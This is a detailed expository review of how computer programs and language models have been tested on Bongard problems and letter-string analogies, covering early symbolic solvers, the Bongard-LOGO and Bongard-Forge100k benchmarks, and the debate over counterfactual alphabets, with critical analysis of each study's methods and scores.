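Maksimov's program of about 1975 read each picture as a raw grid of cells from punched cards and had no detectors for circles or triangles. It had about sixteen basic operations. Some redrew a picture, for instance by keeping only its outline or filling in its dents. Others split a picture into connected parts, rejoined some of the parts, or measured area, length, slope or position. The program applied these operations to the training pictures, then to the results, and so on, until it found a chain of operations that returned yes for every picture on one side and no for every picture on the other.

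Depeweg and colleagues had to supply the word ALIGNED for figures that lie on a straight line. Maksimov's program had no such word but could build the concept by separating out the small figures, recombining them into one picture, filling in the space between them and measuring the thickness of the result, which is thin if the figures lie on a line. In another problem, small dots form an arrow that points left or right. The program had no concept of an arrow, but it could tell the two directions apart by the shift between the centre of gravity of the filled shape and that of its outline.

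Maksimov tested his program on 48 problems and gives the rule it found for each. The problems were prepared for the program rather than taken from Bongard's hundred. Most have four pictures on each side, and some repeat others with a few pictures added. He had designed the program to solve this kind of problem, so its 48 out of 48 is not comparable with 35 out of 100. The times are still striking for a computer with 4,000 words of memory, most of which the program itself filled. The easiest problem took 15 seconds, and the slowest he lists took five and a half minutes.

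Like Bongard, he used the word "superstition" for a rule that fits the pictures but that no person would accept. Superstitions can arise when a program is free to draw the line between "large" and "small" anywhere. His program therefore set a threshold only where the measurements fell into separate clusters, as Bongard had proposed. At his suggestion, L. Dunayevsky tested this criterion on people, using problems in which the figures varied in six properties, two of which mattered. When one of those two did not fall into clusters, people took almost twice as long. Depeweg and colleagues use a similar test for words such as LARGE, which apply only if the gap between the groups is big enough to notice.

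Well-chosen examples also helped this program. It took 4 minutes 25 seconds on one problem with eight pictures, but three minutes with four more that ruled out an irrelevant difference in size.

The program did not find the same things easy as people do. It readily detected differences in outline length, which people find hard to see. It tried rules about a figure's absolute position before rules about the relative positions of two figures, while people do the reverse. Maksimov admits that the program could solve some problems that are very hard for people but sometimes could not learn to tell a triangle from a square. It might well have failed to solve No. 6, the easiest kind of Bongard problem for a person.

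### Programs that redraw the pictures

Sonwane and colleagues tried to have the computer develop the higher-level vocabulary. They used DreamCoder, a program synthesis system, and gave it simple drawing commands such as "move forward" and "pen up". For each of the twelve pictures, DreamCoder searches for a short program that draws it. When a piece of code is useful repeatedly, DreamCoder stores it as a new command. It created commands for drawing circles, polygons and spirals this way.

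A second program converts each drawing program into logical facts that list the commands it used and the pen's position and direction after each one. Aleph, which uses inductive logic programming as RF4 does, then searches for a rule that holds for the six programs on one side only. For no. 24, where the left-hand boxes contain a circle, the rule is that the program uses the circle command. For no. 36, the rule is that a triangle is higher on the page than a square.

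Nobody had to describe the pictures by hand, but the pictures were not Bongard's either. Sonwane and colleagues made their own versions of 14 problems, and the system solved eight. It cannot work directly on hand-drawn images. The six failures show what it lacked:

| No. | Problem | Why the system failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | convex / dented | no commands for such shapes |
| 14 | large / small total length of line | no way to draw arbitrary curves |
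| 94 | position of a solid shape | no way to draw a solid fill |
| 40 | points on a line / not on a line | the search could not find the drawing programs |
| 85 | three lines / five lines | the search could not draw five irregular lines |
| 96 | number of sides, shown by hatching | too many lines to draw |

Phaeaco had little trouble with Bongard problem No. 85. A person can count five lines in a picture without being able to redraw it exactly, because an exact copy must include every detail, even those that don't matter.

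One of the eight successes would also count as a superstition by Maksimov's standard. For no. 21, where the solver has to spot a small figure, the system learned to accept a box if it contains a polygon whose side length is less than its number of sides. An octagon with sides seven units long would count as small and a triangle with sides four units long would not, although the octagon is many times larger. Sonwane and colleagues count the problem as solved because the rule separates the twelve pictures and can pass for a measure of size. They do not report trying it on new pictures.

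### Perceiving while building the rule

All these solvers choose what to measure with little or no guidance from the rules they are considering. Weitnauer and colleagues' model, PATHS, mixes measuring with considering rules. It works on a new kind of puzzle, the physical Bongard problem, in which each picture shows objects subject to gravity and the rule may concern what happens next. For example, the objects on one side might be stable and those on the other about to fall. PATHS checks this by running a physics simulation, which takes a lot of computation, so there is good reason not to measure everything in advance.

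At the start, PATHS is told only which objects each picture contains. It looks at two pictures at a time and repeatedly perceives a feature, checks a hypothesis, or combines two hypotheses into a more specific one. In a sample run, each left-hand picture contained one object and each right-hand picture contained two. PATHS first detected that two objects were close together and formed the hypothesis that the rule for the right side was "an object close to another object". This hypothesis fit the second pair of pictures but failed on the third. Some pairs later, PATHS happened to count the objects and formed the hypothesis "two objects", which it confirmed on a second pass through all the pictures.

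Promising hypotheses also affect what PATHS perceives. It is more likely to examine the objects and features in those hypotheses, and it can adjust the threshold for applying a word to suit the problem. Weitnauer and colleagues show two problems that share a picture of a triangle diagonally up and to the right of a rectangle. PATHS describes the triangle as above the rectangle in one problem and to the right of it in the other, because the remaining pictures differ. PATHS therefore has the dependence on context that Linhares called for, but only for relations between objects, not for the objects themselves.

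PATHS doesn't have to find the objects, because its input is a vector drawing, a file that already lists each object's outline and position. Weitnauer and colleagues justify this by saying that image recognition had largely solved object detection. That may be true for photographs, but in Bongard's original problems it is often unclear what counts as one object.

Weitnauer and colleagues tested people and PATHS on 22 physical problems. PATHS can solve 13 of them, and its overall success rate was about 40 percent, against about 45 percent for people. Both did better when similar pictures from opposite sides appeared next to each other, which makes the important difference stand out. Both did worse when the neighbours were similar pictures from the same side, because a shared but irrelevant detail then looks like part of the rule. These effects are better evidence that PATHS resembles human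 learners than the correlation between how hard each problem was for people and for PATHS. That correlation was only 0.33 over the 13 problems compared, and it rose to 0.74 after the researchers removed problem no. 31.

In that problem, the circle can escape from its surroundings in the pictures on one side but not in those on the other. People solved it quickly, describing the circle as trapped, imprisoned, boxed in or protected. PATHS has 34 built-in feature detectors but nothing that corresponds to being trapped. It could solve the problem only by finding that the circle "can move up", which happened to be enough for those pictures. The rule would probably fail if a circle's only way out were to the side.

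## Bongard-LOGO, the same problems as pictures and as drawing programs

The solvers described so far each worked on a few dozen puzzles, mostly with a vocabulary that people had written for them. Neural networks learn their own vocabulary, but they need thousands of examples, and Bongard left only a hundred problems. In *BONGARD-LOGO*, Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) had a computer generate 12,000 more. The computer draws each picture from a short list of commands, which the researchers published with the pictures. Because a system can be given the same problem as pixels or as symbols, Bongard-LOGO is a natural place to test whether the puzzles are easier as symbols. In April 2026 two researchers reported that language models given the commands beat a vision-language model given the pictures by up to 28 points, though much of that gap comes from the design of their test.

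### How the computer makes a problem

LOGO is a programming language in which a "turtle" moves across the screen and leaves a line behind it. Bongard-LOGO uses only two drawing commands, line and arc. Each command also sets a length, a turn and a style, which can be plain, zigzag, or a row of small circles, triangles or squares. Nie and colleagues made three types of problem this way:

| Type | Problems | What the six positive pictures share |
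|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 3,600 | the same random sequence of two to nine strokes, including their styles |
| Basic | 4,000 | one or two shapes from a library of 627, such as a fan and a trapezoid |
| Abstract | 4,400 | one or two of 25 attributes, such as convex, symmetric or necked |

Six negative pictures break the rule. In a free-form problem, the generator can make a negative picture by changing a single command, for example from a straight line to a zigzag. In the other two types, a zigzag counts as a straight line. The solver has to work out from the twelve pictures whether style matters, which is the kind of dependence on context that Linhares wanted. Bongard-LOGO includes his example of the crossings, where the same drawing counts as "four straight lines" in one problem and "six straight lines" in another.

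The generator chooses size, position and rotation at random, and no rule depends on them or on the distance between two shapes. This excludes many of Bongard's own rules, such as large versus small shapes in no. 2 or a triangle above a circle in no. 36.

### What the switch to classification loses

Nie and colleagues replaced Bongard's open-ended format with classification because classification matches few-shot learning, a standard machine learning task, and needs very little hand-written specification.

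The scores are harder to interpret as a result. If a solver knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

An accuracy of 65 percent could therefore mean that the solver understood 30 percent of the problems and guessed on the rest, or that it compared pictures by rough similarity on every problem and never had a rule.

The networks train on 9,300 problems before the test, whereas someone who opens Bongard's book has not practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Nie and colleagues kept only one of the 25 attributes out of training, "eight straight lines", and they chose it because networks that had seen other numbers of lines should learn it easily, so their "novel" test is a mild one. The generator also samples its examples, while Bongard picked each of his to steer the reader away from wrong rules, and the solver built by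 Depeweg and colleagues relied on that careful choice.

### Scores of networks and people

The 1,800 test problems fall into four splits. The free-form split has 600 problems, with shapes one stroke longer than any in training. The basic split has 480, with new pairs of shapes. The two abstract splits have 400 problems with new pairs of familiar attributes and 320 with an attribute left out of training.

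Nie and colleagues tested eight networks and twelve people. Each person answered 20 problems per split, with the two abstract splits counted as one. The researchers then divided the people into two groups of six, according to how carefully they had followed the instructions, and called them experts and amateurs. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Solver | Free-form | Basic | Abstract, new pairs | Abstract, new attribute |
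|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| WReN | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 |
| ProtoNet | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| Best of the eight on each split | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| People who skimmed the instructions | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | (same) |
| People who followed them carefully | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 | (same) |

WReN, a network for another kind of visual intelligence test, reached 78.7 percent on its training problems, but it had mostly memorised them and scored roughly at chance on new ones. ProtoNet did better by assigning each new picture to the side with the nearer average. This rule separates two classes with a hyperplane, and ProtoNet applies it to features the network has learned instead of raw pixels.

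The networks could recognize the shapes well enough. In an experiment in the appendix to *Bongard-LOGO* (2020), the same kind of network learned from 28,000 labelled drawings to tell convex shapes from the rest, and classified 97.0 percent of new ones correctly. The harder part is working out from twelve pictures that convexity is the attribute that matters. Mixing the problem types in training made this worse. Training on free-form problems alone, where style always matters, raised the best score on that split from 66.3 to 74.5 percent.

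The appendix also describes an early attempt to connect pictures and commands, in which Nie and colleagues trained a network to recover the drawing commands from the pixels before training it on the puzzles. It scored 68.2, 75.7, 67.4 and 71.5 percent on the four splits, better than all eight other networks. On the abstract problems, it did about as well as the people who had skimmed the instructions.

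Later networks did much better from pixels alone. Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, noticed that most methods processed each picture separately. For every feature, they subtracted the average over the problem's twelve pictures and divided by the standard deviation, so a feature that is the same in all twelve has no influence. This raised a nearest-neighbour method's average accuracy from 64.4 to 74.2 percent, and their best system reached 75.3. That system got only 60.8 percent on about 200 problems in the original Bongard style, which it had not trained on, so its skill depended heavily on training with similar pictures.

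Song and Yuan (2024), in *Triple-CFN*, trained an ordinary 18-layer network on the images and got 88.1 percent on free-form problems, 97.9 on basic ones, and 76.0 and 75.8 on the two abstract splits. Training on free-form problems alone raised the free-form score to 97.9, another sign that the types interfere with each other. A network trained on thousands of these problems can thus come close to careful people on two of the three types without any symbolic input.

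### Commands for language models, images for Gemini

Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, tested models that had no special training on these puzzles. Twelve language models received the commands for the six positive pictures, the six negative ones and the new one. These were openly available models that the researchers ran themselves, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model that Google had released in May 2025, received the thirteen images. Both sides answered 500 questions from each of the four splits. The table gives accuracy in percent and averages the two abstract splits, which Vaishnav and Tammet call human-designed:

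| Input | Solver | Free-form | Basic | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Commands | twelve language models | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| The same steps in English | twelve language models | 79.3 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Commands plus the rule itself | twelve language models | 79.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |

On free-form problems with commands, individual models scored from 56.2 percent (the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1) to 96.2 percent (Phi-4-Reasoning). Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that current systems are weak mainly in how they represent pictures, not in how they reason. They call the result with commands an upper bound, since the commands come directly from the generator. In real use, a system would have to recover them from the image, as Sonwane and colleagues tried to do by searching for drawing programs.

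One of their examples shows what the language models had to read. The rule is "unbalanced trapezoid right_triangle AND uneven band four arcs", and these six commands draw the first shape in a positive picture:

```
line_normal_1.000-0.500, line_normal_0.283-0.875,
line_normal_0.200-0.875, line_normal_0.583-0.086,
line_normal_0.500-0.664, line_normal_0.500-0.750
```

Each command gives a style, a length and a turn. A turn of *t* means (*t* − 0.5) × 360 degrees to the left, so 0.500 is straight ahead and 0.750 is a left turn of 90 degrees. With the pen starting at (0, 0) and facing right, the commands work out like this:

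| Turn first | Then draw | Pen ends at |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | (1, 0) |
| left 135° | 0.283 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| left 135° | 0.200 | (0.8, 0) |
| right 149° | 0.583 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| left 59° | 0.500 | (0, 0.5) |
| left 90° | 0.500 | (0, 0) |

The pen has drawn a trapezoid with a small right triangle attached at one corner, but the words "trapezoid" and "triangle" don't appear in the input. The first line is both the base of the trapezoid and one side of the triangle. Finding the two shapes requires geometric reasoning, so these commands contain less of the answer than the hand-written list "triangle(t1)" did for Bongard's no. 6.

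The language models probably did not do this geometry, though. In the English version, Vaishnav and Tammet put each turn after its line instead of before it, so following the steps exactly produces an open line that crosses itself, with no trapezoid or triangle. The models still scored higher on free-form and basic problems with the English steps than with the commands. A model can do well on garbled instructions if it only compares one set with another, because all thirteen sets are garbled in the same way.

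### Matching strings in the free-form problems

In free-form problems, the rule is the sequence of strokes. The commands do not include size, position or starting direction, so the positive pictures should all have the same strokes written in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code could solve the problem by comparing the new picture's commands with those of the examples. Solving the same problem from pixels is hard, because the solver has to recover the strokes from a drawing that the generator has rotated and resized.

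The models' errors fit this explanation. On free-form problems they accepted 98.5 percent of the pictures that followed the rule but rejected only 61.4 percent of those that broke it. They almost always recognised a repeated sequence but often missed a single changed command in a long list.

Vaishnav and Tammet ran two controls on nine of the models to see whether they relied on structure or just on which commands were present. In one, they randomly reassigned the twelve examples to the positive and negative sides. In the other, they shuffled the order of the new picture's commands. They kept the original correct answer in both. The first row below averages the same nine models' ordinary scores:

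| Commands | Free-form | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| Examples reassigned between the sides | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| New picture's commands in random order | 57.5 | 64.1 |

Shuffling the commands lowered the free-form score by 21 points, which shows that the models used the order. But a program that only matched strings would lose just as much, because it would find no match for any shuffled sequence, answer "negative" every time and score 50 percent. The control shows that the models did more than count commands, but not whether they matched strings or abstracted.

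Reassigning the examples is the more revealing control. It removes the information about which side is which, yet the models kept about two thirds of their margin over chance on free-form problems, and Phi-4-Reasoning still scored 86.8 percent. Vaishnav and Tammet correctly reply that the mixed sides may still contain patterns that happen to fit the new picture. The most likely such pattern is a sequence that occurs six times among the twelve examples. A model can detect the repeated sequence and accept anything that matches it without using the labels.

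The abstract problems don't allow this shortcut, because many different shapes are convex or symmetric. The models averaged 61.0 percent on them, which by the guessing formula corresponds to knowing the answer to 22 percent of the questions. Giving the models the rule in words raised the average only to 61.1 percent. If they already had the rule, they lacked the ability to tell from a list of lines and turns whether a shape satisfies it. However, the prompt that Vaishnav and Tammet print for the commands-only condition already includes the line that gives the rule, so the two conditions may have differed less than intended.

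### Were pictures and commands really compared?

None of the twelve language models received the thirteen images, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are for images only. The difference between 50 and 78 percent could therefore come from the models as well as from the input. A model that gives the same answer every time would also score close to 50. Raghuraman and colleagues had already shown the pictures to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which averaged 65.0 percent over the four splits. The same kind of average for the twelve language models with commands is 67.2 percent. The two tests used different samples and prompts, but their results make a general gap of 20 or 30 points between pictures and commands unlikely.

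Vaishnav and Tammet also tested four models that accept images, but their main table reports the results confusingly. Given commands for everything plus an image of the new picture, these models averaged 62.4 percent on free-form problems. A row labelled "visual baseline" gives 62.6 percent. If the label were right, images alone would work as well as commands, and the paper's main conclusion would be wrong.

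The label is almost certainly wrong. In the appendix, Vaishnav and Tammet write that the model received only the new picture as an image and the twelve examples as commands "in all cases". They also describe the baseline's prompt as "purely visual", which contradicts this. But a model that saw one picture and no examples could not do better than 50 percent, so the examples must have reached it in some form. The baseline probably had the same commands and the same single image, with a shorter prompt that did not explain the notation. If so, the figures 62.6 and 62.4 compare two prompts and don't show whether the model does better with pictures or with commands.

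Three of the four models, Gemma 3 in two sizes and Qwen2.5-VL, were also among the twelve, which allows a fairer comparison. With commands alone, they averaged 75.2 percent on free-form problems and 65.9 percent on basic ones. With the image of the new picture added, they averaged 66.8 and 57.0 percent. The models did worse with the image, although Vaishnav and Tammet describe its effect as negligible. The prompts also differed, so the image may not be the cause.

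The researchers could complete the comparison simply by giving Gemini the commands, or by giving Gemma and Qwen all thirteen images, as others have done with grid puzzles in text and image form. So far, their test shows that commands make free-form problems much easier, for a reason peculiar to those problems, and help untrained models only a little with abstract shapes. Song and Yuan's trained network scored 15 points higher on the abstract problems from pixels than the language models did from commands.

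A program can also represent the rule rather than the picture. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) had a system propose rules as adjustable programs and fit them to the images. The system exceeded average human accuracy when it combined these programs with rules in ordinary language.

### Bongard-Forge100k: choosing a rule and stating it

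All of these scores are for sorting a new picture. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) went back to asking for the rule. Its collection, Bongard-Forge100k, was published in October 2026 and has 108,797 generated problems. The model receives a single image with six positive drawings on the left and six negative ones on the right. The rules concern counts, sizes, positions, containment, symmetry and similar properties, so the collection restores much of what Bongard-LOGO left out. A small program checks whether a scene satisfies a rule.

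In 3,500 of the test problems, the rule combines two conditions that never occur together in the training problems. One rule, for example, requires more outlined objects than filled ones and also restricts where the filled ones lie. Some negative drawings meet one condition but not the other, so neither condition alone separates the positive drawings from the negative ones.

Xu and colleagues asked models for the rule in two ways. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks a description from a short list, probably four options long, since one untrained model scored almost exactly 25 percent. In the open-ended format, it writes the rule itself. GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026 with no training on the collection, picked the right description for 84.09 percent of these 3,500 problems and wrote the rule correctly for 5.31 percent.

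When a model picks the rule from a list, it only has to check each description against the drawings, and noticing half of the rule can be enough. If it notices that the outlined objects outnumber the filled ones, and only one option mentions this, it can choose correctly without noticing the positions. When it has to state the rule in its own words, it must think of both conditions, and an answer that gives only one counts as wrong.

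The second figure is less certain because of how the statements were marked. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, judged whether each statement meant the same as the reference description. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of its decisions and found that they matched people's 94 percent of the time. But if only 5 percent of the statements are correct, a judge that rejected everything would match people 95 percent of the time. Because the model compares each statement only with the reference description, it can also reject a different rule that fits all twelve drawings. The generator removes problems that a few simple accidental differences would solve, but it cannot exclude every alternative rule.

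A harsh judge could not explain the whole gap. Six percent of 3,500 problems is 210, and if the judge had rejected a correct answer in every one of those disagreements, GPT-6-Sol's rate would rise only to about 11 percent. A length limit may also have lowered its score. Xu and colleagues allowed 192 tokens, or word fragments, for a stated rule. If GPT-6-Sol had the same limit, it had little room to go through the drawings before answering.

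GPT-6-Sol was also only slightly more likely to pick the correct rule from the list when it had stated the rule correctly. On the new combinations, it did both for 4.63 percent of problems. It chose correctly in 87 percent of the cases where the judge accepted its statement, compared with 84 percent overall. For the other 19,297 test problems, whose rules occur in the training set, the figures were 76 and 69 percent. A model that has found the rule should nearly always recognise it, so some of the accepted statements were probably wrong, or some of the listed options were confusing. Xu and colleagues had checked 1,000 test problems by hand and corrected the 34 that had an ambiguous or invalid option.

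They also reversed the task. Given a rule in words, the model had to write a program that draws new positive and negative scenes, which the checking program then scored. Of GPT-6-Sol's 24 programs for the new combinations, 22 ran, and 83.40 percent of all the scenes were on the correct side of the rule, counting those from failed programs as wrong. GPT-6-Sol could therefore apply these rules well when given them in words. Programs that drew random scenes for both sides would score about 50 percent, so this measure, like classification, has a high baseline.

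RuleForge, Xu and colleagues' training method, teaches small open models both tasks. After training, the 3-billion-parameter UniLIP correctly stated 16.46 percent of the new combinations, up from 0.23 percent and about three times GPT-6-Sol's rate. However, its training problems came from the same generator and included reference descriptions to imitate. Another trained model, Qwen3-VL, correctly stated 38.31 percent of the rules it had trained on but only 1.71 percent of the new combinations.

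Xu and colleagues then combined the two tasks. UniLIP had to find a rule in the drawings, describe it, and write a program from that description. When UniLIP was given the correct description of a new combination, 50.09 percent of its scenes were on the correct side of the rule. When it used its own description, 21.20 percent were.

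## Letter-string analogies given to language models

Language models can read letter-string analogies exactly as Hofstadter wrote them, with no drawing to interpret or description to write by hand. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved these puzzles better than university students. Other researchers then shuffled the alphabet, and GPT-3 failed on most of the puzzles while people did about as well as before. The two sides disagreed about whether GPT-3 failed because it lacked abstraction or only because it had difficulty counting. By November 2026, the best model in a new test solved nearly all the shuffled puzzles.

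### GPT-3 against 57 students

Webb and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, without giving it any practice puzzles. They printed each puzzle in square brackets under the words "Let's try to complete the pattern", left the last bracket open, and took whatever the model wrote before the closing bracket as its answer.

Webb and colleagues built the puzzles from six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor or putting a jumbled string in order. In the simplest puzzles, the string to change is another stretch of the alphabet. For example, if abcd becomes abce, then ijkl becomes ijkm. Harder puzzles alter the form of the second string in one, two or three ways, which they call generalizations. The letters may come in pairs (iijjkkll), have an x between them (ixjxkxlx), run backwards (lkji) or be replaced by numbers (1234). Another set uses words instead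 of letters, so that if abc becomes abd, "cold cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot".

Fifty-seven students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each did 28 letter-string puzzles. GPT-3 did better overall, with an odds ratio of 1.76, which means that if students solved 50 percent of a set of puzzles, GPT-3 would solve about 64 percent. Most of its lead came from the simplest puzzles. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of success by about half and the students' by about a third. The same kinds of puzzle tended to be hard for both (correlation 0.7).

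These scores count as correct only the answer that Webb and colleagues thought best. This matters most for strings in reverse alphabetical order, because students and Copycat had both split mainly among three answers to kji.

GPT-3 also did well on other text analogies. It beat 40 students on the Digit Matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell missing. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli later confirmed the effects on this task with an openly available model, in a 2025 replication that reuses the original title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Webb and colleagues called the grids "pseudo-symbolic" input because the numbers are already separated, and they made no claim about solving such puzzles from pictures. GPT-3 was clearly worse than students at choosing which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

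### One convention changed

GPT-3's training data might have included letter-string puzzles. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2024), a comment that first appeared in 2023, points out that Webb and colleagues admitted this possibility during peer review, since a number of web pages discuss the puzzles. A model trained on many solutions could succeed by recalling similar ones.

Counterfactual tasks, which change one convention of a familiar task, can test for recall. Wu, Qiu and colleagues introduced the term in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their examples is arithmetic in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. A solver with a general method for adding should cope, while one that relies on remembered sums should do worse. Across 11 such tasks, Wu and colleagues found that language models did better than chance but much worse than on the ordinary versions. A drop alone doesn't prove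 recitation, though, because most people would also make more mistakes in base 9.

Hodel and West changed the order of the alphabet. They put this list in front of each puzzle and told the solver to use it:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
```

Lewis and Mitchell later used a puzzle in this alphabet as an example. If bfzt changes to bfzn, what does pdic change to? The letters b, f, z, t and n are consecutive in the list, so the rule is the familiar one, "replace the last letter by its successor". The letters p, d, i, c and s are also consecutive, so the answer is pdis. A person can find it by reading along the list.

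Hodel and West also increased the step from one letter to two. The table shows the six kinds of change in the ordinary alphabet and in their harder version:

| Change | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | tnjr → tnjra |
| Successor | abcd → abce | tnjr → tnja |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde | njrq → zjrq |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | ttjqhg → tjqhg |
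| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde | tjphg → tjqhg |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde | jtqhg → tjqhg |

Hodel and West gave these puzzles to 121 students at the University of Washington, who did about as well on them as on the original ones. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the puzzles in four of the six categories. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, and they note that neither requires the solver to bring in a new letter. This is good reason to think that GPT-3 could handle unfamiliar strings of letters but could not use the new order.

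### Accuracy by alphabet and by difficulty

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven alphabets at each level, and also replaced letters with invented sequences of symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released by 2023. The human participants were paid and recruited online.

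On the simplest puzzles, people were about as accurate with rearranged alphabets and symbols as with the ordinary alphabet. All three models were less accurate than people even with the ordinary alphabet. Their accuracy fell further when the alphabet was rearranged, and dropped sharply again with symbols.

A longer study by the same pair, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), added the harder puzzles. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages over all the alphabets:

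| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People have a large advantage over the models only in the first row. Adding a single generalization cut people's accuracy by more than half, and their scores on symbol alphabets then fell substantially too. GPT-3's average of 33.3 percent, which appears close to the human score, leaves out the hardest cases because OpenAI withdrew the model before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on the symbol puzzles in the same row. The evidence that people are robust to a new alphabet and models are not is therefore strong for simple puzzles but weak for complicated ones.

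GPT-3's lead over people in 2022 also depended partly on which people took the test. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original test, GPT-3 scored about what Webb and colleagues had reported, but Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the simplest puzzles than the Los Angeles students in the original study had.

### Did the models know which letter came next?

A model might fail these puzzles because it ignores the new alphabet. To check, Lewis and Mitchell gave the models each alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given one. This table shows percent accuracy on pairs with at least one moved letter. Lewis and Mitchell could not ask GPT-3 about preceding letters because it was no longer available.

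| Letters moved | GPT-3, next | GPT-3.5, next | GPT-4, next | GPT-3.5, previous | GPT-4, previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 89 | 100 | 49 | 93 |
| 5 | 76 | 95 | 100 | 72 | 97 |
| 10 | 85 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| 20 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 98 |
| Symbols | 100 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 100 |

GPT-4 answered questions about the new alphabets almost perfectly but solved only 45 percent of the simplest analogies. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models generally understood the alphabets and failed for other reasons.

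Oddly, GPT-3.5 was worst at naming the previous letter when only two letters had moved, and much better when twenty had. One plausible explanation is that the model falls back on the order it already knows when a list looks almost like the ordinary alphabet. The 49 percent figure is based on only 28 pairs, so this evidence is tentative.

### The reply, with code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argue that language models do poorly with shuffled alphabets because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models are known to count badly. They tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on Hodel and West's alphabet, with steps of one and two. It got 21.7 percent right when it had to answer at once. Letting it reason in words first helped a little but left it well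 below people. A version that could write and run small programs did about as well as the people they recruited online, but it got 22.5 percent right when told not to run code.

The 2024 preprint of the reply, Webb and colleagues, prints a full example. The puzzle says that qahv changes to qahm and asks about kwbf. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up each letter's position, counting from zero as programmers do:

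```
q a h v  →  12 13 14 15
q a h m  →  12 13 14 17
k w b f  →   3  4  5  6
```

The model identified that the last number had increased by two, added two to the 6, and looked up the letter at position 8, t. Its answer, kwbt, is correct.

In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58 percent. It solved every puzzle that asked for a successor or an extended sequence with steps of one. It solved none of the 20 puzzles that required fixing a sequence, but 16 of its 20 wrong answers there followed another valid rule.

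Problems that use a shuffled alphabet can have more than one reasonable answer. If xlwrt changes to xlwft, the intended reading is that r was out of place and f repairs the sequence. In tjphg the letter out of place is p, so the answer is tjqhg. But one could equally read the change as moving the fourth letter back five places in the shuffled alphabet, which turns tjphg into tjpng. Lewis and Mitchell found that people gave answers of this kind too.

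This reply supports much of the original claim. GPT-4 found rules in an alphabet that no one would have written about before 2023, and it usually explained them correctly. Its accuracy was nearly the same when Webb and colleagues tried a second, new alphabet, so it had not memorized Hodel and West's puzzles. GPT-4 also converted the letters to numbers without human help, whereas people had written the facts for RF4 and the Structure-Mapping Engine. Webb and colleagues compare this conversion to the way people solve a hard problem by turning it into a familiar one.

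The reply also makes a concession, since the original claim was about GPT-3 answering in one go and the reply defends GPT-4 with a programming tool. Without the tool, GPT-4 failed on puzzles that people solve by glancing at a list. Once GPT-4 had converted the letters to 12, 13, 14, 15, the remaining step was a kind of number pattern common in ordinary text. The success therefore shows that GPT-4 could find a good representation, but it is weaker evidence about whether it could reason in an unfamiliar one.

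Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that solving these puzzles requires knowing each letter's numerical position in the reordered alphabet. They argue that a solver can see that n comes after t without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string domain.

They are right that the puzzles don't require positions, but Webb and colleagues have one strong piece of evidence for a narrower version of their own claim. They gave GPT-4 two letters from the shuffled alphabet and asked how far apart they were, with distances ranging from two places back to two places forward. It was right 10.8 percent of the time. Together with Lewis and Mitchell's check, this suggests that GPT-4 could name the letter after t but often could not recognise that n was one step from t. To solve an analogy, it has to recognise the step in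 the example and then take the same step in the new string. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4, and giving a distance as a number may be harder than noticing that two letters are neighbours, so this reading is likely but not certain.

Another result poses a problem for the counting explanation. With code available, GPT-4 failed nine of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a step of two, because it assumed the step was one instead of running code to measure it. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle. But working out the rule includes deciding that the step size needs checking, which GPT-4 did not do.

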